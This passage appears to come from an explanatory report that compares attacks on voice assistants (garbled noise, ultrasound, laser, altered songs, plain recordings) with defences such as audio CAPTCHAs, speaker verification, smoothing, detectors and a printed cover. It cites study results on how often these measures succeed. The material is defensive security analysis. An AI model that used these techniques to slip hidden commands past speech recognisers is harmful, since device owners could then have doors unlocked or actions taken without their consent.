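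Carlini and colleagues considered preventing this with audio CAPTCHAs, puzzles of distorted speech that people are supposed to be able to solve and computers are not. They gave Google's recogniser 50 puzzles from each of two systems in use at the time, and it transcribed more than half of one set and more than two-thirds of the other without a mistake. Such puzzles become less secure as recognisers improve. Because such challenges are also tedious, the team suggest keeping them for commands that are harmful or hard to undo, such as unlocking a door but perhaps not switching on airplane mode.

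Checking the speaker's voice is less tedious, and by 2016 both Google and Apple offered it as an option. It would stop many strangers from using plain recordings of their own voices, which none of the other automatic defences is designed to do. But it sometimes rejects the owner, needs training for each user, and can't work on a public kiosk that has no earlier sample of the person's voice. Attackers can also imitate a voice. Carlini and colleagues cite a computer imitation of George W. Bush made from ten minutes of his speech, and in the DolphinAttack tests some synthetic voices woke a phone trained on a different one.

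They left open whether a single garbled sound could pass both the voice check and the speech recogniser. This seems likely, since Abdullah and colleagues later found that their garbled recordings also worked on two systems that identify speakers.

### Does protection against one attack carry over to another?

The table shows whether the automatic defences that examine or filter the signal might help against each of the five signals. "Untested" means the defence could plausibly help but its designers reported no test. "No" means there is little reason to expect it to help.

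| Defence | Plain recording | Song with a faint addition | Garbled noise | Ultrasound | Laser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | No | Attacks on speech need a much louder change | Untested | No | No |
| Hearing-threshold filter | No | Attacks need a louder change | No | No | No |
| Detector for garbled commands | No | Untested | Caught 99.8% of a familiar kind and 69.3% of an unfamiliar one | Untested | Untested |
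| Comparing microphones | No | No | No | 99% accuracy | Untested |
| Printed cover | No | Stopped similar attacks at their usual distances | Untested | Stopped attacks at their usual distances | Blocked the light, but nobody tried a command |

The printed cover protects against the widest range of attacks because it combines separate defenses. Its cavities stop ultrasound, its coil disrupts altered audio, and its opaque resin blocks light. Without the coil, it would presumably still stop ultrasound but let altered audio through.

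A 2016 experiment by Carlini and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that smoothing might help against garbled noise. They randomly deleted a share of the samples in each recording before sending it to Google's recogniser. They reasoned that the machine can barely recognise garbled commands to begin with, so a little damage should make them unrecognisable without doing the same to normal speech. Smoothing also damages the input, though by adding noise rather than deleting samples.

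Deleting 8% of the samples reduced the share of garbled commands that the recogniser transcribed correctly from 42% to 27%, and lowered accuracy on normal speech by about one percentage point. Deleting 20% reduced the share to 7% but lowered accuracy on normal speech by 14 points. Smoothing might not work as well, because it includes training the recogniser to handle damaged audio, which could also help it recognise garbled commands.

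Training a recogniser on noisy speech could also make ultrasonic attacks easier. With the larger amount of noise added, DeepSpeech2 got 63% of words wrong before Olivier and Raj trained it on noisy speech and added voting, and 12% wrong afterwards. An ultrasonic command often reaches the recogniser as faint, distorted speech, and a recogniser that copes better with noise would probably transcribe more of those commands correctly. Engineers who measured only resistance to small changes would record the training as an improvement.

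Feather and colleagues found that a network's resistance to small changes didn't determine how recognisable its metamers were to people, which is a more direct reason not to substitute one test for the other. A team that wants protection from both altered songs and garbled noise therefore has to test for both.
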